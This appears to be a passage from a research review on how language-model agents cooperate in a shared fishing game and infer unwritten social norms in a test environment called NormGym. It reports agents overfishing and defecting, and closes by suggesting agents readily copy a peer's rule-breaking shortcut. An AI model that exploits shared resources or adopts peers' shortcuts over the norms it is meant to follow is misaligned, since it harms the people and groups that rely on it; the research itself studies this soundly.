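A run lasted until the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. Groups that could neither see their peers' results nor vote survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could see the results but not vote lasted only slightly longer, averaging 17.6 rounds, while those that could vote but not see the results averaged 27.1. When the agents in vote-only groups started with selfish instructions, the average was 38.2 rounds.

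Copying successful peers works poorly in this setting because an agent that overfishes does well until the stock runs out. Agents that copy based on payoff in the simpler games have the same weakness when they imitate a lone defector. Voting gave the agents an explicit norm to follow, but it helped some models more than others. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other models.

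Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation. Some groups with altruistic instructions fished so little that a member starved, which ended the run even though nobody had defected. Gupta and colleagues kept punishment available in all these comparisons, so they did not test whether language models need it. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the best available.

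### Inferring a norm or imitating it

An agent can copy its peers without understanding which of their behaviours the group enforces. Li and colleagues tested this with eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly in NormGym. They gave all the background agents an extra habit that was unrelated to the norm and carried no sanctions. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. Its success on those six norms therefore came from more than copying what everyone did.

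The more common problem was that models failed to work out the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of cases when it had to infer the norm and in 91% when Li and colleagues told it the norm. The models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps and then changed little, although the models kept breaking the rule and receiving sanctions. Training on similar norms raised a small model's success rate from zero to only 13.7% at best.

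In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. It kept this belief after seeing others make 173 such moves without punishment, and revised it only when one of its own moves was punished.

The 173 examples did not affect the model's behavior, but in Vaid's results a single example was often enough to change an agent's. The difference may come from how much the agent has to infer. A submission in Vaid's record dealt with the same problem the agent faced and usually had a verdict beside it. In NormGym, the agent has to pick out the relevant moves from hundreds and work out which rules they exclude. If this explanation is right, language-model agents will pick up a peer's shortcut more easily than the unwritten norm it breaks.
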